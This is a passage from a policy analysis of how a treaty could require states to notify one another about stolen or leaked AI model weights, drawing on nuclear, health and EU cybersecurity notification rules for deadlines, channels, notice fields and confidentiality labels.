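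Unnecessary notices do more harm here than in public health, because each one may prompt a recipient to look for the stolen file. Recipients also grow used to false alarms and may be slow to act when a serious notice arrives. A small office could properly read thirteen notices a year, or about one a month. At 125 a year, or more than two a week, officials would probably start to skim them.

The best way to control the number of notifications is to exclude trivial events before scoring begins, for example by counting only breaches in which someone gained access to the weights themselves, as the redrafted duty does. Governments can then exclude more cases with little risk where there is a clear reason not to notify, such as when the weights are encrypted and the key is safe. Raising the cut-off score is worse because it would also exclude cases in which officials are unsure. Governments could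 still raise it later if experience showed that breaches scoring 5 or 6 almost never mattered.

### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Annex 2 has listed the same four diseases for automatic notification since 2005, and the list still works because smallpox is as dangerous as it was then. A list of AI models would be out of date within months. If a treaty set its threshold at the level of the best closed model in January 2026, and open models trailed closed ones by four months, anyone could download a model of that level by May. States would then be reporting thefts that gave the thief little beyond what was already public.

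A fixed threshold can also become too high. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power, so a rule based on the size of the training run will miss more dangerous models over time. Raising the threshold to reduce unnecessary notices would make this worse.

With a fixed threshold, a company can tell in advance whether its model is covered, and a government cannot change the answer after an embarrassing theft. A threshold that moves with the best open model gives less certainty, because someone has to compare the models and others may dispute the result.

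The best compromise is to put the test in the treaty and name the models in separate government lists. Each entry would expire after six months unless new tests showed that no open model had caught up. If a model were stolen after its entry expired, officials would still use the five questions to decide whether they must notify other states, much as they assess cholera under the IHR.

Gomez and colleagues cite the EU's yearly review of its banned AI practices as a precedent for updating their own conditions for escalation. A yearly review would be too slow here, since an open model could catch up with a listed one and leave the entry out of date for half the year. But an entry should lapse only after a test, rather than on a schedule, because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether future open models will keep pace.

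The government running that test may want its own company's model off the list, so it should have to share the results with a testing body in at least one other state, which could repeat the comparison. If the two bodies disagreed, the model would stay on the list.

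## Setting the deadlines

The event that starts a reporting period can matter more than the period's length. A government that must send a notice within 24 hours of finishing its assessment can spend a month on the assessment and still be on time.

Neither nuclear treaty sets a deadline in hours, but the IHR and two European laws do. The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity rules for organisations that provide important services, including the cloud and data centre companies that may store model weights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. The table draws on the IHR as the World Health Assembly amended them in 2024, the current NIS2 text in the EU's EUR-Lex database, and the DORA limits in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025).

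| Rule | Who reports | Event that starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNM | State | Not specified | "As soon as possible" |
| Early Notification Convention | State | A nuclear accident that may affect another state | "Forthwith" |
| IHR, event at home | State | The state's own assessment | 24 hours |
| IHR, risk found abroad | State | Receipt of evidence | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
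| IHR, enquiry from WHO | State | WHO's request | 24 hours |
| NIS2, early warning | Organisation | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours |
| NIS2, informing other states | State | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| DORA, first report | Financial firm | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |

### When the clock should start

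The IHR's main deadline, 24 hours to notify WHO, starts only once national officials have assessed the event, and Article 6 sets no time limit for that assessment. Annex 1 requires only that national officials be able to assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. A state that met that standard and then notified on time would inform WHO within about three days of the report reaching the capital. Local and regional health offices must act "immediately", but the rules give no number of hours, so days may pass before national officials hear anything.

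The IHR's other deadlines are better models because the state cannot delay when they start. When WHO asks about a rumoured outbreak, the state has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If WHO's Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours on whether an event is an international emergency, the Director-General moves on to a formal procedure.

DORA combines both kinds of deadline, and a treaty on weights could do the same. A government would send a notice as soon as the decision instrument required one, and no later than 24 hours after receiving the company's report, even if the assessment was unfinished.

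Health officials may need 48 hours for laboratory tests. Assessing a weight breach should take less time, because officials can score much of the decision instrument in advance and do not have to wait for missing facts.

The company's reporting clock also needs a clear starting point. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A company could admit that it knew about an intruder but deny knowing that the incident was significant, and so argue that the clock had not started. In the Fireworks AI breach, if the clock had started only when there was proof that models were affected, it might have started weeks late.

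For weights, the company's deadline should run from when it has reason to believe that someone had unauthorized access to them. The company should be treated as knowing whatever its security staff and contractors know, or managers could delay the deadline by not asking them. The government's deadline should run from when it receives the company's report or credible information from anyone else, such as an employee or a foreign police force.

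### Staged reports in European law

Article 23 of NIS2 divides reporting into stages, so an organisation does not have to choose between a fast report and a complete one.

- **Within 24 hours of becoming aware:** an early warning, which indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could feel the effects.
- **Within 72 hours of becoming aware:** a notification with a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any available technical traces that could help others recognise the same intruder.
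- **On request:** an interim report.
- **Within one month of the 72-hour notification:** a final report on the cause, the effects and the response. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead, and a final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

The national cyber response team should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the organisation wants it. This gives a company a practical reason to report early.

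DORA counts its second deadline from when the firm submits its first report. A bank that first reports 2 hours after becoming aware of an incident must send its second report by hour 74, while a bank that waits until hour 24 has until hour 96. This slightly penalises the faster bank. NIS2 avoids the problem by counting both deadlines from awareness, and a treaty on weights should also count both from the same event.

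A final report after a month makes less sense for a stolen model, which may stay dangerous for much longer. Updates every 30 days for as long as the reporting duty lasts would work better.

Article 23(6) of the EU's NIS2 Directive is the closest existing rule to an interstate duty. When an incident affects two or more member states, the national authority must inform the other affected states and the EU's cybersecurity agency "without undue delay". EU lawmakers gave companies 24 hours but set no fixed deadline for governments. That may be tolerable among states that share an agency and a court. But officials who are reluctant to warn a rival will rarely consider a delay undue, so a treaty that includes rivals needs a fixed deadline.

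The EU is revising these rules, but the time limits look likely to stay for now. The European Commission proposed a package of changes, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. In a May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member governments, changed where organisations send their reports but kept the 24-hour and 72-hour limits. The Council also asked the Commission to report on common deadlines across several EU laws. Under a new article on cross-border incidents, governments are asked only to "aim at facilitating" reports to several countries and have no deadline for informing each other.

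The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). A day later, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

### A theft discovered after nine days

Suppose an intruder copies a company's best model on day 0. On day 9 the company finds that the intruder had access to the weights, and on day 20 its investigators confirm that they were copied. The table shows the latest day on which other states would learn of the breach under each rule. In the first four rows, the government takes two days to assess the breach and one to send the notice, as a well-run health ministry would under the IHR. In the last row, it has 24 hours for both.

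| Company's deadline after discovery | Company reports | Government finishes assessment | Other states hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California | Day 24 | Day 26 | Day 27 |
| 5 days, as in the EU Code | Day 14 | Day 16 | Day 17 |
| 72 hours, as in New York | Day 12 | Day 14 | Day 15 |
| 24 hours | Day 10 | Day 12 | Day 13 |
| 24 hours, with 24 hours for the government | Day 10 | Day 11 | Day 11 |

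The California and New York rows assume that lawmakers have removed the condition that someone must first die or suffer injury.

Under California's deadline, the longest delay is the 15 days the company has to report. In every other row, it is the nine days before discovery, which make up most of the eleven-day total under the fastest rule. If open-weight models catch up with the stolen one after about four months, more than a fifth of that time has passed when a notice arrives on day 27, compared with less than a tenth on day 11.

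A short deadline can still produce a late notice if it runs from a late event. If the company's 24 hours ran from the confirmed copying on day 20, even the fastest rule would produce a notice only on day 22. The EU Code's five days, counted from the discovery on day 9, would produce one on day 17.

Once both deadlines are 24 hours, shortening them further gains little. Halving the government's deadline would save 12 hours, whereas finding the intruder on day 4 would save five days. Domestic rules on logging access to weights therefore help foreign governments more than a 12-hour deadline would.

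Warnings from abroad can also lead to earlier discovery. The IHR give states 24 hours to report evidence of a health risk outside their territory, and a treaty on weights should include the same rule. Suppose Norwegian police find the stolen file on a rented server on day 3 and tell the company's government on day 4. That government's deadline starts running immediately, and other states hear by day 5, six days sooner than under the fastest rule in the table.

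Weight theft may become harder to detect early. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compression could cut the time needed to move weights out of a data centre from months to days. A company would then be more likely to discover the theft only after the copying had finished.

### Speed against error

A government that sends a notice within a day will sometimes warn of a theft that did not happen. Whether it should wait depends on how often its suspicions are right. Suppose a share *q* of suspected thefts are real, and waiting *d* days would show which ones. Waiting avoids the false alarms but delays every genuine warning by *d* days. It is worthwhile only if one false alarm does more harm than this many days of delay to one genuine warning:

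*d* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

For a wait of six days, the result is 18 days if three quarters of suspicions are right, 6 days if half are, and about 16 hours if one in ten is. These shares are invented, since nobody has a record of enough weight thefts to estimate the real one. The calculation supports a quick notice when the evidence shows access to the weights, but not for every intrusion into a company's network, since most intrusions will not involve the weights.

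The formula makes waiting look better than it is in two ways. It assumes that six more days will settle the matter, but more time won't recover missing logs. It also treats every day of delay as equally harmful, when the first few may be the only ones in which police can seize a server or a platform can block a file before it spreads.

False reassurance is worse than a false alarm. If a government tells other states on day 10 that nobody copied the weights, and learns on day 20 that somebody did, those states may have stopped looking for the thief because of what they were told. Early warnings should therefore leave open whether the weights were copied unless the evidence has settled it, and the rules should set a separate deadline for corrections.

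### Delaying a notice for a police or intelligence operation

A notice could sometimes ruin the best chance of containment. For example, police may have found the server holding the stolen file and be planning to seize it the next morning. If a hundred governments hear about the theft that night, the news may reach the thief, who can move the file within hours.

Investigators can rarely be sure that the server they are watching holds the only copy of the stolen weights. Intelligence officers also nearly always have a reason to ask for more time, because they learn more the longer they watch. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks abroad remain exposed to a danger their governments know nothing about.

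Neither Article 23 of NIS2 nor the IHR's duty to notify has a clause that lets authorities delay a report for an investigation. Leaving such a clause out of a treaty on weights would probably not prevent delays, because governments would instead rely on a general security exception, such as Article 6 of the CPPNM, which has no time limit. A narrow exception for investigations, with a fixed time limit, is safer than leaving the clause out.

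The draft below sets the time limits and the exception together.

> A State Party shall send an early warning within 24 hours of receiving a company's report, or other credible information, about a weight breach. It shall do so even if its assessment is unfinished, unless the evidence already shows that no notice is due. It shall send a fuller notice within 72 hours of receiving that information, and an update every 30 days while the duty lasts. It shall correct any important error within 24 hours of discovering it. A minister who does not direct the agency running an operation may delay the warning for up to 72 hours if sending it would probably prevent the recovery of the copy or the arrest of the thief, or endanger someone's life. A judge may extend the delay once, for up to 72 hours. No delay applies to a State whose help the operation needs, or to a State that the thief is known to be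 preparing to attack. The delay ends at once if anyone uses, moves or publishes the copy. When the delay ends, the State shall tell the recipients how long it lasted. Within 90 days, an independent reviewer with access to the full record shall decide whether the delay was justified, and the State shall send the other Parties the conclusion.

The head of a police force or intelligence service should not grant the delay, because the request would come from their own staff. A judge would be more independent than a minister but may be harder to reach and brief at night, so the draft involves a judge only for the extension. In a country where one minister controls both the police and the intelligence services, the head of government could make the first decision.

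Paragraph 3 does not allow a delay just to gather intelligence on how the thief uses the model. Any such use would harm or endanger somebody, so paragraph 4 would end the delay as soon as the use began. During a delay, the government could still send companies and foreign agencies technical advice that does not mention the theft.

In the example above, a 72-hour delay would move the notice from day 11 to day 14, and an extension would move it to day 17. That is as late as the notice would be under the EU Code's five-day deadline, so a delay for one operation could cancel all the time saved by faster reporting. By then the government would have had time to collect the facts, so it should send the fuller notice straight away instead of an early warning.

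The reviewer should record whether each delay led to an arrest or the recovery of a copy. If, after several years, few delays had done so, the parties would have good reason to shorten or remove the exception.

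## Choosing the channel: a central body or direct contact between states

A government with 24 hours to send an early warning can call other governments directly or send the warning to a secretariat, a standing international body that passes it on. A call is the quickest way to warn one state. A secretariat can reach far more states and treat them alike, but governments have to create it, fund it and remain members of the body it serves.

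### How existing rules route a notice

The CPPNM relies on direct contact between states. The notifying state chooses whom to tell, and no one, including the IAEA, has to pass the information on.

The Early Notification Convention combines direct contact with a central body. Under Article 2, a state must notify the IAEA of an accident, and can notify the affected states either directly or through the agency. Article 4 then requires the agency to inform every party to the convention, every IAEA member, any other state that the accident may physically affect, and relevant international organisations. A country that has joined neither the convention nor the agency can still get a warning. Affected states receive the technical details automatically, while other parties and members have to ask the IAEA for them.

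Article 7 requires each party to name a point of contact that is available continuously. The IAEA must also have one and keep an up-to-date list of the others. Article 9 allows parties to make additional arrangements among themselves, such as a direct line between two neighbours.

Under the IHR, every notice goes through WHO. A state must notify WHO through its National Focal Point, which WHO can reach at any hour. The 2024 amendments, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the state carries out the rules at home. A state can give both jobs to one office or separate them, so that the staff who communicate with WHO do not also have to run national policy.

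Unless the notifying state agrees, Article 11 generally bars WHO from sharing the information in a notice with other states until WHO has declared an international emergency or another listed exception applies. If a state refuses WHO's help in assessing an event, then under the amended Article 10, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough.

That restraint makes some sense for outbreaks, because other governments may ban travel in response to early rumours, and WHO has experts who can assess the danger first. It would work badly for stolen weights, because other governments would lose time they could use for repairs while a central body decided how serious the breach was.

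### Speed, reach and secrecy

| | CPPNM | Early Notification Convention | IHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fast for any state that gets a call | Fast for affected states, and the IAEA must inform the rest at once | Fast to WHO, but other states may wait |
| **Reach** | States that the notifying state selects | All parties, all IAEA members and other affected states | WHO, then other states if a condition for sharing applies |
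| **Small states** | Depend on the notifying state's choice | Get the same first notice as large ones | Wait as long as large ones |
| **Secrecy** | Few recipients | Very many recipients | One recipient at first |
| **Dependence on an organisation** | Low | Moderate | High |

Direct calls are slow when there are many states to warn. If each call takes ten minutes, one official needs 22.5 hours to reach the other 135 parties to the Early Notification Convention, which is nearly all of a 24-hour limit. Five officials could finish in 4.5 hours, but they may also be needed for the investigation. A secretariat can send one message to all the parties at once. Connecting each of the 136 parties to a central body would also take only 136 secure lines, compared with 9,180 to connect every pair.

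A secretariat also protects small states from being overlooked. Officials in a crisis will call the allies they speak to every week. A small country may have no embassy or intelligence contact in the notifying state but still have hospitals that run on the stolen model.

The more states receive a notice, the more likely the news is to get out. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in the first week, the chance that it gets out is about 5 per cent with 5 recipients and about 74 per cent with 135. The 1 per cent is invented, and some governments are much worse at keeping secrets than others, but the risk grows quickly with the number of recipients at any plausible rate. A notice sent to everybody should therefore contain less than one sent to a few states.

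### When a leading state leaves

The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR in July 2025, so they do not bind it. It is unclear whether the earlier version still does, now that the country's withdrawal from WHO has taken effect, on 22 January 2026. States outside WHO can be parties to the IHR, but the regulations are unclear about what happens to a member that leaves. American officials can still tell WHO about an outbreak, but other states can no longer be confident that they are required to.

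A similar departure would do more damage to a system for reporting weight breaches. Outbreaks can start anywhere, so the IHR remain useful without any one country. But the strongest closed models belong to a handful of companies, most of them American. If the United States left an AI secretariat, the system would lose the state most likely to have to report a breach.

The American complaints about WHO mainly concerned its handling of COVID-19, its independence and the size of the US contribution, rather than the duty to report outbreaks. An organisation with many tasks gives governments more reasons to leave, and a government that leaves also drops out of the reporting system. A body that only handled notices would provoke fewer disputes, but it would also be easier to abandon, since a state that left would lose little else.

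The duty is better protected in a treaty that does not depend on membership of the host organisation. A state can be party to the Early Notification Convention without being a member of the IAEA, and Article 15 requires a year's notice to leave the convention. A rule on weights should also keep some direct contact between governments, which can continue if the organisation loses members or money.

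### Two contact systems already in operation

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, set up in 2005, can receive a report at any hour. National contacts post notices on a secure website, and the centre checks the information with the sending state, passes it on and can arrange help. It also runs regular exercises with governments. In March 2022, after fighting caused a fire at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the IAEA put the centre into full round-the-clock operation and published what the Ukrainian regulator told it. The episode is good evidence that a central body can work during a war, but weaker evidence that it would work for embarrassing incidents, because Ukraine wanted the world to know what was happening at the plant.

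The UN's Global Points of Contact Directory is a much lighter arrangement. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs has run it since May 2024 for urgent cyber incidents, and more than 100 of the UN's 193 members joined within the first year. Joining is voluntary, and a state can name a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both. UN staff periodically send test messages to check that someone replies.

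The UN office keeps the directory but does not receive or forward incident reports. Governments use the directory to contact each other privately, which is one reason there is little public evidence of how well it works in a real attack. The test messages can confirm that a phone number is current, but not that a government would use it to admit that a company had lost a dangerous model.

The directory is still a good starting point for weight breaches, because most of them will begin as cyber intrusions. Having two contacts is also sensible, because a technical officer can start searching logs while a diplomat deals with the political consequences.

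### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced after a summit in September 2026 that they had agreed to set up their own direct channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to alert the other side to serious AI incidents, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

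The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council called them "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The difference may be only branding, but an official who wanted to stay silent could argue that a stolen mid-range model was not "super intelligence".

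EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents to report or what to do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Stolen weights increase this danger because investigators in Beijing who traced a criminal attack to an American model might suspect the US government.

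The two governments' interests are also closest on theft by criminals or terrorists. Bessent said in May that the two governments would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Weight theft would be an obvious first subject for the channel.

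It is not yet clear which American office would send the message. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches to federal officials. Bessent, who has been explaining the talks with China, runs a different department. If one department receives the company's report and another handles contact with Beijing, a written rule should require the first to alert the second at once.

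Even a bilateral channel that worked perfectly would leave out every other country that relies on the stolen model. Two states could set one up under a wider treaty, as Article 9 of the Early Notification Convention allows for nuclear accidents.

### Which body could receive the notices

No existing organisation is ready to act as the secretariat, but several have part of what it would need.

| Body | What it could offer | What it lacks |
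|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Staff who can test models; the United States as a member | China as a member; an emergency role |
| IAEA | A working emergency centre; the United States and China as members | A mandate to deal with AI |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | A list of cyber contacts in more than 100 states | A role in receiving and forwarding notices |
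| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | A UN-wide role in AI policy | An emergency centre |
| EU AI Office | A legal role in receiving developers' incident reports | Member states outside the EU |
| Interpol | A secure police network covering nearly every country | Freedom to take up political or military matters |

The first of these is the former International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in 2024. AISI lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network took its new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

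Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, consider the network the most viable future home for teams of experts who would respond to AI crises across borders. Their main reason is that the institutes already test models together and have agreements with the leading developers. They accept that governments would have to expand the network's mandate, and suggest starting with allies that already share intelligence.

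This supports using the network as an adviser more than as a secretariat. Its members can tell a worried government what a stolen model can do, but its new name reflects a closer focus on measurement, and a group of allies cannot give states outside it equal treatment. The Paris declaration of November 2026 also keeps the network in a technical role. In the text published by Government.nl, the signatories recognise that the network can help make evaluations comparable. For rapid alerts, they want to build on existing incident-response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

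The EU has some relevant experience. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack. But the AI Office receives such reports as a regulator, and the US government might hesitate to send sensitive notices to an office that can fine American companies.

Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political or military matters. It could help if a criminal gang stole model weights, but if a foreign intelligence service stole them, there would quickly be a dispute about whether Interpol could act.

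Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN's digital office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. They also warn that forums that work by consensus are too slow for an emergency. That warning applies to collective decisions, but a secretariat that only forwards a notice does not need its members to agree first, provided the treaty gives it no power to hold or edit the notice.

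The most practical choice is a small notice desk beside the UN's cyber directory, staffed around the clock and able to get technical advice from the evaluation network. The directory already has contacts in many countries, and its host does not regulate AI companies. But the UN would need new money and a new mandate for the desk, and some states will distrust any UN body.

Governments could test the system on a smaller scale first. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders, beginning with common incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said that expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). A pilot among a few friendly countries could show whether the forms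 make sense and whether contacts respond at night, but not whether rivals would report to each other.

### A direct call followed by a limited entry

A treaty can get most of the advantages of both channels by having states use one and then the other. The notifying state would call the few states in most danger, then give the secretariat a short entry for all the others to read. The entry would confirm the breach, give the broad type of model involved and name an office to contact.

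> Each State Party shall name a diplomatic and a technical point of contact, with a deputy for each, so that one of each is available at any hour. The notifying State shall first call each State where the copy may be, each State that the thief appears to be preparing to attack, and each State whose essential services depend heavily on the model. Within 12 hours of the first call, and in any case within the time limit for an early warning, it shall send a short entry to the Secretariat, which shall forward it unchanged within one hour to all Parties and to any other State that the breach could harm. If the Secretariat cannot forward the entry in time, the notifying State shall send it to the same States itself. The notifying State shall also send its fuller notice to the States it called, and respond promptly to any other State that asks for more information. These duties apply whether or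 not a State Party belongs to the organisation that hosts the Secretariat.

To prepare for paragraph 2, a government should ask the developer of each model on its confidential list which hospitals, banks and power companies abroad rely on it. The government should then rank countries by how much of an essential service depends on the model, since ranking them by number of users would favor large countries. A small country that runs its whole hospital system on one model may be in more danger than a large one with millions of casual users.

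Suppose a company reports at 9 a.m. that an intruder has copied its best model to a server in Singapore. By 11 a.m. the government has called Singapore, where police can try to seize the server. By 1 p.m. it has called eight countries whose hospitals or banks depend on the model. The government must send the secretariat the entry by 11 p.m., twelve hours after the first call, and every other state has it by midnight. Without the 12-hour limit, the government could wait until 9 a.m. the next day, giving the countries it called a much longer head start.

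The order also suits the exception for police operations. During a delay, the government would still call the states the delay doesn't cover, such as Singapore in this example. It would hold the entry until the delay ended, when the 12-hour limit would start.

Some governments will complain that they should have been called directly. To deal with these complaints of favouritism, the notifying state should record whom it called, when and why, and give that record to an independent reviewer afterwards. Other governments will object that the entry could reach the state behind the theft, which may itself be a member of the channel. Keeping the entry short limits what that state could learn.

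The secretariat should log when each entry arrived, when it went out and which states acknowledged it. It should also send every contact an unannounced practice notice twice a year, at night or on a public holiday, and publish the share that replied within an hour.

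## Writing the notice and protecting what it reveals

A notice about a weight breach has to give other governments enough information to protect their people without helping anyone find the file, repeat the theft or profit from the news. The same fact can help with both protection and misuse, so officials have to decide what to send, and to whom, for each field of the notice.

### Adapting the nuclear list

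Article 5(1) of the Early Notification Convention, in the Centre for International Law text, lists eight kinds of information that a state must send to affected states after a nuclear accident. The state must provide only the data "then available" to it. A rule on stolen or leaked weights should include the same limit, so that a government cannot use one missing fact as a reason to withhold the rest.

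| Nuclear accident | Weight breach |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the intruder had access, when the company found out and which system held the weights |
| Facility or activity | The model, and the organisation that held the copy |
| Assumed or established cause | How the weights probably got out |
| Form, quantity and composition of the release | How complete the copy is, whether it is encrypted, what dangerous abilities the model has and what state its safeguards are in |
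| Weather and water conditions | Routes by which the copy could spread, such as a forum where criminals sell data |
| Results of monitoring | Sightings of the copy, or signs that someone is using it |
| Protective measures outside the site | Steps that the company and the government have taken or plan |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Expected development, such as sale, publication or an attack |

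The nuclear list has no field for what the notifying state needs from others. Under Article 6(2) of the World Health Assembly's text of the IHR, a state's follow-up reports cover the difficulties it faces and the support it needs. A notice about stolen or leaked weights needs a similar field because the notifying state may want foreign police to seize a server.

The notice's field on completeness should give an estimate of how much of the file the thief has and state whether that part would run. The phrase "incomplete models" in Fireworks AI's announcement, quoted by Claims Journal, is too ambiguous for this. It could mean whole copies of models still in training, which might run normally, or fragments of finished models, which would not run. The announcement also covered a separate breach on 24 October, through an outside cloud provider, so each event needs its own reference number.

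Officials should also separate what they know from what they suspect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its first public notice about the July attack, did this well. The company confirmed access to some internal datasets and credentials, said it was still checking whether the breach affected customers' or partners' data, and reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. "No evidence of tampering" is a weaker claim than "no tampering", and foreign officials reading a notice in their second language may miss the difference. Using three fixed terms, "confirmed", "suspected" and "ruled out", would make such differences clearer.

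### What each field gives away

| Field | What a recipient gains | What someone else could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time and system | AI companies can search their logs for the same days | The thief learns which visits investigators have found |
| Assumed cause | Companies can close the same gap | Other hackers can attack companies that have not closed it |
| Model | Users learn whether they are exposed | Downloaders learn what to look for, competitors may learn of an unreleased model, and investors can sell shares early |
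| Completeness | Officials learn whether the thief has a working model | A buyer learns whether the copy is worth the price |
| File fingerprint | Hosting platforms can recognise and block the file | Downloaders can search for the file and check that it is genuine |
| Dangerous capabilities | Governments know which services to protect first | Criminals learn what the model is good for |
| Safeguards | Officials can estimate how soon misuse could begin | The thief learns which safeguards are weakest |
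| Encryption | Officials learn whether they have more time | The thief learns whether to go back for the key |
| Steps taken | Governments avoid repeating work | The thief learns which accounts are closed and which servers police are watching |
| Expected development | Governments can plan how long to stay alert | The thief learns what investigators expect and can do something else |

In most fields of the notice, officials can reduce the danger by giving the conclusion without the evidence. A foreign health ministry needs to know that a stolen model could help an amateur attack hospital networks, but it does not need the test tasks that showed this. A notice can also say that a skilled team could remove the safeguards within days without explaining how. The scores from the decision instrument are already at about this level of detail. The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration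 agreed to publish non-sensitive results of model evaluations in a standard format, according to the text on Government.nl. If they do, notices could describe capabilities on the same scale.

This approach does not work for a file fingerprint, which is only useful in full. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and every exact copy of the file gives the same code. Nobody can rebuild a model from its fingerprint, but a criminal who is offered a famous model has to worry that the file is fake, and a published fingerprint would let them check for free. Only governments that can pass the fingerprint to hosting platforms should receive it.

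The assumed cause is the most useful field to other AI companies and probably the most dangerous one to disclose. If the intruder used a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, the notice should include protective steps, such as switching off the affected feature, but not how the attack works. If the government names a suspect, it should do so in a separate message.

### Three rules on secrecy

Suppose Spain receives a notice and wants to warn the hospitals that use the stolen model. Whether it may do so depends on which treaty's confidentiality rule the drafters copied.

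| | CPPNM, Article 6(1) | Early Notification Convention, Article 5(3) | IHR, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | States protect what they receive in confidence | States may use the details freely | WHO does not make a state's notice generally available to other states |
| Exception | The sender consents to further sharing | The sender gives the details in confidence | The sender agrees, or a listed condition applies |
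| Could Spain warn its hospitals? | Only with the sender's consent, if the notice was confidential | Yes, unless the notice was confidential | Spain may not have the information yet |

Under the CPPNM rule, a state that receives information in confidence may give it to "third parties" only if the sender agrees. A hospital is most naturally a third party, so the rule would stop Spain from sharing the information with one without consent, and that sharing is what makes a notice worth sending. Spain could ask for consent, but the request would reach the notifying state when its officials were busiest. The rule is reasonable for plutonium, where the people who need the information are mostly police and border guards.

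The Early Notification Convention's rule is better because under it Spain could act at once. But a nervous government can mark the whole notice as confidential, and the treaty does not specify what a recipient may then do with it.

Article 11 of the IHR lets WHO release the information once it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries. WHO may also release it if control measures are unlikely to work, if the state cannot carry them out, or if the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international measures. It must consult the state first. For stolen weights, control measures would nearly always be unlikely to work, even in the first hour, so a secretariat that followed this rule would release almost everything.

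One part of Article 11 is still worth borrowing. When WHO shares a state's information with other states, it may also inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account. After a leak, keeping the model's name secret protects nobody, and the company's customers need to know whether the rumours are true.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far a recipient may pass information on, so that recipients can warn the right people without asking each time. A British government centre for infrastructure security established it in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, launched the current version in August 2022. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, and the examples apply them to model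 weights.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | The address of a server that police are about to seize |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | How investigators are tracking the copy |
| AMBER | People who need it in the organisation and among its clients | The name of the stolen model |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A general warning to security staff |
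| CLEAR | Anyone | A public statement after a leak |

AMBER is the most useful label because FIRST's definition of "clients" includes the organisations served by a team with national responsibilities. Spain's cyber agency could therefore give the model's name to a hospital that uses it, without asking the notifying state. The sender can also add limits, such as allowing a fingerprint to go only to hosting platforms. In an email or chat message, a label goes directly before the information it covers, so one notice can carry several labels.

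The protocol has no legal force of its own. FIRST states that it is not a formal classification scheme and is not intended to affect freedom-of-information laws. A journalist might obtain an AMBER notice through a records request. The CPPNM would not reliably prevent this either, because it only requires parties to take protective measures "consistent with their national law". A treaty on weights should make the labels binding and require each party to exempt notices from disclosure for as long as the notices could help a thief.

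Even binding labels would not keep a notice secret for long. Suppose again that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it. With nine governments, the chance that it gets out is about 9 per cent. If each government then passes it to ten hospitals or banks, there are 99 recipients and the chance rises to about 63 per cent. A government should therefore pass on only the fields that a hospital needs, usually the model's name and the defensive advice.

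### Whether the security exception would swallow the duty

Article 6(2) of the CPPNM, in the Centre for International Law text, threatens the duty to notify more than any leaked notice would. It excuses a state from providing information that its law does not permit it to communicate, or that would jeopardise its security or the physical protection of nuclear material. A rule on model weights that copied this exemption would give a reluctant government three arguments for staying silent.

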